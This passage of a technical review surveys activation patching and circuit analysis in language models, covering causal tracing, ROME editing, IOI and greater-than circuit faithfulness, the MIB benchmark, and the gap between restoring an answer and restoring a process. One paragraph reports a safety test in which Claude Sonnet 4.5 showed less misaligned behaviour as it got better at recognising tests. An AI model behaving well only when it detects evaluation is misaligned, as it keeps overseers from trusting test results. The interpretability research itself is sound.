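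The zeros for the descriptions are misleading in a different way. The model does use the descriptions, but their text is the same in both prompts, so the patch had almost nothing to restore. *Deneb-Vritra* found their influence by blocking attention from the markers to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17. With this attention blocked, the model followed the misplaced name on 90.6% of swapped prompts in the second pair of prompt types, up from 75.0%.

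On the original prompts, the model does about as well with either the names or the descriptions as it does with both. Its accuracy was 90.3% normally, 90.6% when the markers could not attend to the names in any layer, and 88.4% when they could not attend to the descriptions. But swapping the names makes the model fail on most prompts, because a wrong name competes with the description while a missing name does not. Whether the names count as necessary therefore depends on whether the experimenter removes them or replaces them with misleading ones. Li and Janson draw the same distinction between deletion and spoofing.

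### Causal tracing

The most influential restoration test in language models is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know where a model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their main experiments used 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly.

Causal tracing is a form of denoising that uses random noise as the corruption. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and then restored the residual stream to its clean value at one token and one layer. They repeated this for every token and layer, using ten noise samples per prompt.

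They defined two quantities in terms of the probability of the right answer *o*:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The recovered fraction is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, both measured in probability. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points.

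Restoration worked well in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction there. The other, a new finding, was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring that single state at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points, or 47% of the total effect.

Meng and colleagues then restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6.

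Meng and colleagues also tested how a restored state's effect depends on later layers. They restored the state at the last subject token but held the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention outputs to their corrupted values instead did not produce this pattern. This is stronger evidence about the process than the recovery scores alone, because it suggests that the middle MLP layers add something that the early states lack.

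Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism based on these results. The middle MLP layers receive a representation of the subject at its last token and output properties the model has memorised about the subject. These properties accumulate over several layers, and attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

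Results for individual facts vary a lot around these averages. The best fixed window of ten MLP layers recovered about 35% of the total effect. When Meng and colleagues chose the best window separately for each prompt, the average probability reached 23.6%, a recovery of about 82%. Some of this increase comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores, but the best place also differed between prompts. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name.

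### From tracing to editing

Meng and colleagues tested their mechanism by changing the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP, *W*, as a memory that maps a key to a value. The key $k_*$ is the average neuron activation at the last token of the subject. The value $v_*$ is an MLP output that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle, and ROME finds it by optimisation. The edited matrix is

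$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

Here *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and the vector $\Lambda$ has the value that makes $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. This choice disturbs the other memories in the matrix as little as possible.

After GPT-2 XL was edited, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the original answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and around layer 18, close to where the strongest MLP effects had appeared in tracing. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the traced layers store the facts.

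That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues made it for each fact separately in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work best for the facts with the strongest tracing effect there. They traced 652 facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

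At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and its successor usually edit, but editing the usual layers still changed those facts.

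Part of this result could be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also scored the edits on paraphrases, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points. The result also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activations.

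They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In the closest version, the edit had to make the model give the right answer even with noise in the subject. Tracing added the most to the variance explained in this version, but still at most 3.2 percentage points. It added no more than about 1 point when the task was to erase or strengthen a known fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information accumulates in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. Tracing is used to find which activations carry the fact in the current model, while editing tests which weights could change the answer. The researchers still credit tracing with revealing the role of the MLP layers at the last subject token, which is also the best token for ROME edits on average.

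### Later evidence on location

One reply to this result is that tracing measures the wrong effect. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested several methods that rank components by their effect on the output, including causal tracing. Editing only the top-ranked components was often no better than editing the whole model, in line with Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues suspected that these methods favour the components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, and give too little weight to those that look the fact up.

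They therefore located the lookup step by its intermediate results. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on each layer and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For other facts, they identified the components that write the answer directly to the logits, then used path patching to find the MLP layers that supply them. Edits to these layers were more robust in two Gemma models and Llama-3-8B. The old answers were harder to recover with multiple-choice questions, and retraining on half of the edited facts brought back fewer of the others. This suggests that locating components can help with editing if the experimenter looks for a particular step of the process.

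Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, questioned the reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location. They tried to make the answers of Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, more truthful. Probing had identified 16 heads as the likely location of truthfulness. With a standard steering method, editing those heads worked much better than editing random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

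The difference vanished when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits to the 16 selected heads were about as effective as training all the heads, but so were many edits to 16 random heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, editing any one of five was enough, and none of the five had high probing accuracy. So ROME's success at the traced layers is weak evidence that the facts are stored there. By the same reasoning, successful edits elsewhere don't show that tracing was wrong.

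The average pattern also appears in newer models. Park and Jo's *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces facts in two conventional models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several passes. All four had the same site in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token.

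For facts to which the intact model gave a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, peak recovery at that site was 78% in LLaMA and 14% in LLaDA. Park and Jo conclude that recall in the diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions. This would lower the score because, as with the AND gate, restoring only a few of the activations that the model needs together has little effect.

Park and Jo tested two diffusion models and found that the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best layers to edit in LLaDA, but not in Dream. Across layers, the rank correlation between tracing effect and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers. They therefore chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly. The correlations compare averages over many facts, so even the high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict the fact-by-fact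 result of Hase and colleagues.

The layer where tracing peaks for a fact can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three prompts. The peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". A peak therefore describes how the model handled a particular prompt and cannot by itself identify where the fact is stored.

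## How much behaviour published circuits recover

Published circuits for simple tasks usually recover about 85% to 100% of a model's behaviour when researchers test them on the kind of prompt used to find them. Some scores fall far below this range, and the same circuit can score 87% or 99% depending on how it is tested. The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small.

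### The IOI circuit

In the IOI task, the model must complete a sentence with the name that appears only once, such as "Mary" when "John" appears twice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to find every attention head involved. Across 100,000 prompts, the intact model had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

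The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect the repetition, and the S-Inhibition Heads use this signal to steer the Name Movers away from "John" and towards "Mary". Smaller groups support these steps, including backup heads that take over when an experimenter ablates the Name Movers. The circuit also includes the two Negative Name Movers, which make the right name less likely, a behaviour researchers now call copy suppression.

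To test their 26-head circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside it. They calculated the averages separately for each sentence template, using prompts with three unrelated names, so the replacement values preserved the sentence's grammar but not the information about which name was repeated. The full model's logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit retained 87% of it. The MLP layers kept running, and the model cannot do the task without them, so the 26 heads are only part of what produces the answer.

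Faithfulness cannot reveal a missing part if the rest of the circuit is enough to produce the answer. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them, as in an OR gate. A researcher who found one would measure perfect faithfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness, which removes the same set of heads *K* from the circuit *C* and from the full model *M* and compares what is left:

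$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

*F* is the average logit difference. If the circuit is complete, this gap is small for every subset *K* of the circuit. In the example, removing the known circuit empties *C* but leaves the second copy in *M*, so the gap is large.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap, and found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the intact logit difference (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence). The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test. The subsets from this last search mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of them.

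The third criterion, minimality, asks whether every head is needed. For each head *v*, the researchers looked for a set *K* of other heads such that removing *v* as well makes a difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Removing *K* first matters because other heads may do the same job as *v*. All 26 heads passed, but the required effect was small, only 1% of the intact logit difference.

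A comparison with a simpler circuit shows that faithfulness is weak evidence of completeness. When Wang and colleagues left out the backup and negative heads, the circuit came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Yet tests that removed random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. When a search chose the heads to remove one at a time, the two circuits did about equally badly.

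The circuit helped predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. The model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts when Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned "John" instead. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

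### Why the IOI circuit scores both 87% and 99%

In October 2026, Geng and colleagues retested the published IOI circuit and reported that it gave the same answer as the intact model in 99.00% of cases, including matches where both were wrong. The original 87% is instead a share of the logit difference.

The change of measure is enough to explain the gap. If the circuit's logit difference were 13% smaller than the model's on every prompt, the same name would still have the higher logit each time, so their answers would agree 100% of the time. The same would be true if the difference were 90% smaller. The newer score therefore doesn't show that the circuit is more faithful than its discoverers thought.

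Geng and colleagues also represented the circuit as 963 connections instead of 26 heads, took replacement values from other prompts instead of using averages, and used only one order of the names. Miller and colleagues had found that ablating connections tends to raise this circuit's score and that taking replacement values from other prompts tends to lower it, so the net effect of these changes is hard to predict.

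### Circuits for other tasks

In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, measured the total probability of valid years minus the total probability of invalid ones. The intact model scored 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

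Their circuit consists of seven attention heads, which pass on the start year, and the last four MLP layers, which favour later years. They gave the rest of the model sentences whose start year ended in "01", which makes almost any answer look valid. The score fell only to 72.7%, about 89% of the intact model's score (the paper gives 89.5%). When they instead gave the "01" sentences only to the circuit, the score was −36.6%. In Geng and colleagues' test, a version of this circuit with 235 connections chose a valid year 99.67% of the time. This measure again does not reflect how strongly the model prefers valid years.

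The lowest score is for docstring completion, in which a four-layer model without MLPs completes the documentation of a Python function. Geng and colleagues found that the published circuit gave the model's answer 34.00% of the time. The circuit has 24 connections, which may be too few. Four automated search methods, limited to the same number of connections, found circuits that averaged between 28% and 37%. An eight-head circuit for predicting the letters of acronyms agreed with GPT-2 small 87.67% of the time.

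Researchers have since found circuits in larger models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* studies Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on the subject-verb agreement task from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which a model must choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". *Sparse Feature Circuits* built its circuits from features, which are directions in activation space that a separately trained network extracts, while the newer paper builds them directly from MLP neurons. About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness on held-out sentences, and mean-ablating those neurons removed almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. The circuit contains only MLP neurons, so the test left the attention heads intact, just as the IOI test left the MLP layers intact.

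Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, kept 5% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and replaced the values of the rest with values from other prompts. The circuit for addition recovered 92% of the logit difference, while the circuit for entity binding, in which the model must recall which object is in which box, recovered 60%.

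Activation patching gives comparable numbers in models that also process images. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, made pairs of bar charts in which one bar differed in height by one axis tick. When they ran the model on the altered chart, they restored the activations of the image tokens covering the changed part of the bar. Over 500 pairs, the recovered fraction averaged 78% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 94% in InternVL3.5-8B.

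Restoring the unchanged body of the bar still recovered 33% and 49%. Some tokens at the boundary cover both parts of the bar, and the image encoder may also have spread information about the height to neighbouring tokens.

| Task and model | Kept or restored | What the rest received | Measure | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 26 heads, all MLP layers | Averages over prompts with other names | Logit difference, no baseline | 87% | Wang and colleagues |
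| IOI, GPT-2 small | 963 connections | Values from other prompts | Same answer as the model | 99.00% | Geng and colleagues |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 7 heads, 4 MLP layers | Values from "01" prompts | Probability difference, no baseline | 89% | Hanna and colleagues |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 235 connections | Values from other prompts | Valid answers | 99.67% | Geng and colleagues |
| Docstring, four-layer model | 24 connections | Values from other prompts | Same answer as the model | 34.00% | Geng and colleagues |
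| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | 8 heads | Values from other prompts | Same answer as the model | 87.67% | Geng and colleagues |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama 3.1 8B | About 200 MLP neurons | Averages | Logit difference | Almost 100% | *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* |
| Addition, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5% of connections | Values from other prompts | Logit difference | 92% | Rai and colleagues |
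| Entity binding, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5% of connections | Values from other prompts | Logit difference | 60% | Rai and colleagues |
| Chart reading, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B | Image tokens at the changed part of the bar | Left as in the run on the altered chart | Log-probability margin | 78% and 94% | Niu and colleagues |

Seven of the nine circuit scores lie between 87% and 100%, and the other two are 34% and 60%. Averaging them would mean little, because they measure different things. The IOI and greater-than circuits each score more than ten percentage points higher in their second row than in their first. Readers can interpret a percentage only if they know the measure, the baseline, the replacement values and the size of the circuit.

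### Circuit size and cut-offs

High scores are common partly because researchers choose the size of the circuit. According to Rai and colleagues, researchers usually rank the connections by importance and add them until the circuit reaches a target, generally at least 80% faithfulness. A published score just above the target therefore mostly reflects where the researcher stopped adding connections.

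Recovering the last few percentage points of a model's behaviour can require many more connections. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured how many of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections the IOI task requires at different levels of recovery. He trained one copy of the model further on ordinary text, and another on the same text while an algorithm altered its token embeddings to cause errors, which makes a model more robust. Both copies still got more than 99% of the IOI prompts right.

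| Recovered fraction | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, ordinary copy | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Connections, robust copy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In the ordinary copy, 3% of the connections recovered 85% of the logit difference, but recovering 95% took about half of the network. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so in each case fewer connections from his ranking may have been enough.

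Which copy seems to have the simpler circuit also depends on the cut-off. The ordinary copy needs fewer connections at 70%, the two need the same number at 85%, and the robust copy needs an eighth as many as the ordinary one at 95%. Elimadi treats anything below 85% as too incomplete to count as a circuit, but this threshold is a convention, and other researchers use 80%. The original IOI circuit would barely meet the 85% threshold, and the entity-binding circuit in the table would meet neither.

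### MIB and circuits of many sizes

MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests circuits of many sizes to avoid choosing a cut-off. Its circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 if the circuits match the model at every size. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the easy and harder parts of the ARC dataset. The table gives the best CMD for each task and model, with random circuits for comparison.

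| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Arithmetic | – | – | – | 0.00 |
| Colour questions | – | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| ARC, easy | – | – | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| ARC, harder | – | – | – | 0.18 |
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.74–0.75 |

Most of the best results come from methods that use gradients to estimate each connection's effect, which is much faster than patching connections one by one. The science questions are harder to reduce to a circuit than the indirect object identification (IOI) task, even in the same model.

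CMD is an area over all circuit sizes, from zero to the whole model, so a score of 0.11 doesn't mean that a typical small circuit recovers 89% of the model's behaviour. Researchers most want to study small circuits, but those with less than a tenth of the connections cover only a tenth of that range and barely affect the score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 5% and everything from 10% upwards would still score about 0.07.

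The random circuits show the same effect. Their CMD of 0.75 is the score they would get if they recovered nothing even with half of the connections. The score would then be 0.25 below 1 only because the calculation draws a straight line between the half-size circuit and the complete model. So random circuits probably recover almost nothing at any useful size.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also criticises CMD, because a method that correctly identifies components with a strong harmful effect will include them in its circuits, which lowers the circuits' faithfulness and worsens the method's score.

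MIB also includes a small model trained to perform the IOI task with a known circuit, so methods can be checked against the true connections. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. The best method scored 0.81. Patching every connection individually scored 0.28, worse than the random ranking's 0.44, although the same method had the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may have lowered its score. Even so, good recovery in one model did not guarantee that the method would find the right connections in another.

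### Tests against random circuits and ideal circuits

A recovered fraction is easier to interpret beside the scores of other circuits of similar size. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). The experimenter draws random circuits and tests whether the proposed circuit is more faithful than a chosen share of them, such as 90%. The six circuits they studied were far from random by this standard.

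How impressive it is for a circuit to beat random circuits depends on how the experimenter draws them. Hanna and colleagues compared their greater-than circuit with others of similar size and location. Alternatives that broke the path from the input through the heads and MLP layers to the output did very badly, so they were easy to beat. Those that kept a path did better with each component they shared with the original circuit.

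Shi and colleagues also ran three much stricter tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model are equally likely to do better than the other.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the performance of the intact model.
- Minimality: removing any one connection from the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant connection that the experimenter has added at random.

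Two circuits that programmers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed none.

A circuit fails the equivalence test if it does even slightly worse than the model on every prompt, so a circuit that fails can still have a high recovered fraction. The minimality results also differ from Wang and colleagues' because the tests differ. Wang and colleagues could choose which other heads to remove before testing a head, while Shi and colleagues removed single connections from an otherwise whole circuit, so a connection with a duplicate could seem unnecessary. The docstring circuit seems to have no spare connections, but it reproduces only a third of the model's answers. Removing 20% of the connections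 made little difference to two of the other circuits.

### Recovery on other versions of the same task

All these scores come from prompts much like those used to find the circuits. Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits still work when the prompts change but the task stays the same. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. For each version, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit, keeping 5% of the connections, and tested it on 200 prompts from another version. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than that other version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

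The comparison covered 136 pairs of versions across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. Some of these failures may be small, since any loss beyond the noise counts as a failure.

A circuit can recover much less behaviour on prompts that differ from those it was found on. In one set of entity-binding prompts, a list of objects and boxes ("The key is in box D, the rose is in box C") is followed by a question about what one box contains. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93% on such questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Recovery fell steadily as the positions moved further apart. Testing only the first position would therefore have overstated how well the circuit recovers entity binding in general.

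Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for different versions of a task. Failure in only one direction could also mean that one version needs everything the other does and more. The overlap between circuits doesn't show which explanation is right. Median overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways.

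Mixing the prompts before the search can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama using equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts. The addition circuit had scored −17% on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit 12% on addition. The circuit from the mixture recovered 92% on addition and 70% on entity binding, at least as much as each task's own circuit. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit and 28% from both. A reader who saw only its scores might conclude that the model handles both tasks with one mechanism.

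## The difference between restoring the answer and restoring the process

A recovered fraction of 100% could mean any of three things. The weakest is that the model gives its original output again. A stronger claim is that the output again depends on the prompt and on intermediate values as it did in the intact model. The strongest is that the original components are again producing the output.

### Three repairs that all score 100%

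Suppose a model computes (a + b) × c in two steps. One component, the adder, computes a + b, and a later component, the multiplier, multiplies that sum by c. With a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, the adder outputs 5 and the model answers 20. If an experimenter zeroes the adder's output, the model answers 0. Three different repairs bring back the 20:

- Returning the sum: the experimenter puts the saved 5 back in the adder's place, and the multiplier multiplies it by 4.
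- Writing in the answer: the adder stays at zero, and the experimenter writes 20 into the last layer.
- Recomputing the sum: the adder stays at zero, but another component, which was idle in the intact model, adds a and b and passes the result to the multiplier.

Each repair closes the whole gap between 0 and 20, so each scores 100%. The differences appear when the experimenter leaves the repair in place and changes the prompt.

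| Model | Original prompt | c changed to 6 | a changed to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Adder ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum returned | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Answer written in | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sum recomputed | 20 | 30 | 28 |

Writing in the answer restores only the output. Restoring the sum of a and b makes the output depend on c again, but not on a or b, because the experimenter has fixed the sum at 5. Every patch with a saved activation has this limit, because the later steps run again without the patched step. An interchange intervention, which gives an intermediate variable the value it takes on another input, tests more directly whether later steps use that variable.

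The extra component recomputes the sum, so the repaired model gives the right answer on every prompt even though the adder does nothing, and prompts alone can't distinguish it from the intact model. Removing the extra component does distinguish them, because the repaired model's answer falls to 0 while the intact model's stays at 20. Something similar happens in real models when later components adjust to an ablation and part of the behaviour survives. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls this self-repair.

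Whether the recomputed sum counts as process-level recovery depends on how specifically one describes the process. The model has recovered the process "add, then multiply", but not the more specific process "this adder feeds this multiplier".

### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar distinction for explanations of a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Under their definition, an explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations $s_i$ it predicts at each layer *i* closely match the model's activations $x_i$ over a stated distribution of inputs.

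For example, someone might explain the arithmetic model as computing a × c + b × c. This explanation gives the right output for all values of a, b and c, so its behavioural faithfulness is perfect. But on the original prompt it predicts intermediate values of 8 and 12, while the model's intermediate value is 5.

The same comparison works between an intact model and a repaired one. A repair that writes in the answer matches the intact model only at the last layer. If the repair instead recomputes the sum, using an extra component that sits in the same layer as the adder and writes the same 5 to the residual stream, the residual stream totals match at every layer and the repaired model passes the definition. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to match the model's causal structure at each stage, and the repaired model fails that requirement because a different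 component supplies the sum. Matching activations are therefore good evidence that two models compute the same sequence of values, but weaker evidence that they use the same parts.

Researchers can't compare an explanation with the model's true process directly, because the process is what they are trying to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science to this problem. If an explanation predicts the activations well at every layer, and interventions confirm that the model uses what those activations represent, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong. They say an earlier account of how a small network does modular arithmetic meets this standard, while other published explanations do worse when checked layer by layer.

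The argument is weaker if many incompatible explanations pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 circuits that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own. (XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.) On average, each circuit's activations were consistent with about 536 interpretations of the circuit as a set of logic gates. They also searched for places where the network might implement two candidate algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly under interventions, in a total of 159 ways.

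These tests checked intermediate values as well as outputs, but still did not single out one process. However, they only required activations to fall into ranges that stand for 0 and 1, which is looser than predicting the activations themselves. The number of explanations also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. The problem remained in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

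In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory but apparently valid mechanisms for the same model.

### When recovering the answer is enough

For some purposes it doesn't matter which process produced the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the precision an explanation needs depends on its use, so a rough explanation may be enough to steer or monitor a model, while a safety guarantee needs a much more precise one. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position in which several incompatible explanations are acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it.

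Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, defends a version of this position. Its main example is Anthropic's safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. The researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They understood little of what was happening inside the model, but the intervention showed that the original result was unreliable.

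In the same post, the DeepMind team questions recovery scores as a measure of progress. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations in terms of more readable features. One of their measures was how much of its performance the model kept when the rewritten activations replaced the originals. The team improved this score but could not say what a given remaining error meant for any practical use. They now prefer to judge methods by performance on specific tasks, which can include predicting how a model will respond to an intervention.

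Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object that success on a chosen task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail where it matters. In the arithmetic example, the written-in 20 would pass a test in which c is always 4. They cite, for example, probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed. Google DeepMind reports much the same result and also recommends testing on different data, so the two sides disagree less about the evidence than about how much theory is necessary. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state beforehand which alternative explanations a test can rule out.

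The restored 20 is enough for someone who needs the answer to one fixed prompt. Someone who needs correct answers to new prompts also needs the output to depend on a, b and c, but can ignore which component adds them. Someone who plans to monitor or edit the adder needs to know that it computes the sum. Joshi and colleagues say something similar about features. Steering may only require finding the group of dimensions that a concept occupies, while editing a fact requires separating its individual elements.

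Published claims often leave unclear whether a test restored the model's answer or its process. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. A common example was describing a patching result as finding "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the field's unsettled vocabulary, and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

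### Four kinds of evidence about an attention head

Quirke's June 2026 study tests how far a restored answer supports a claim about what a component does. It distinguishes four properties that an attention head might have:

- Necessity: ablating the head damages the behaviour.
- Decodability: a probe can read information about the task from the head's activation.
- Ablation reversal: returning the head's own activation on the same prompt repairs the damage.
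- Cross-prompt transfer: moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the original computation there.

Quirke studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Mistral-7B-Instruct on five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and times. Each kind had 25 prompts and included opposite operations, such as adding hours to a time and subtracting them. Quirke also used questions about facts, such as capital cities, as a further comparison.

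To find necessary heads, Quirke zeroed them one at a time and looked for those whose removal hurt answers to one kind of question more than any other. He grouped the best heads, up to five, into a set for each model and kind of question. Ablating the sets mainly hurt answers to the intended questions in 13 of 18 cases, also caused wider damage in two, and was not selective in three. In Qwen, ablating the five time-question heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time questions and by at most 0.486 on any other kind.

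How selective a component appears can depend on the measure. One Qwen head seemed to matter mainly for arithmetic when Quirke measured log-probability. But ablating it turned 9.2% of arithmetic answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 10.0% of answers to other questions.

Probes could also identify the task from the selected heads. When Quirke combined the five heads in a set, a simple probe identified the kind of question with 76% to 93% accuracy. But randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the kinds of question at least as well, so this information is not specific to the heads that matter. The operation also may not be decodable even when the kind of question is. A probe on the five heads selected for comparison questions in Mistral identified the kind of question with 91.3% accuracy. But a probe on the leading head alone, which Quirke counts as decodable, was only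 4.0% accurate at identifying which comparison a question asked for.

Quirke illustrates ablation reversal with the first-layer Qwen head for time questions described earlier. Its repair scores were 0.82 at prompt positions and 0.06 at answer positions, so the model depends on this head while it processes the question, which is when one would expect it to determine whether to add or subtract.

### Moving an activation to another prompt

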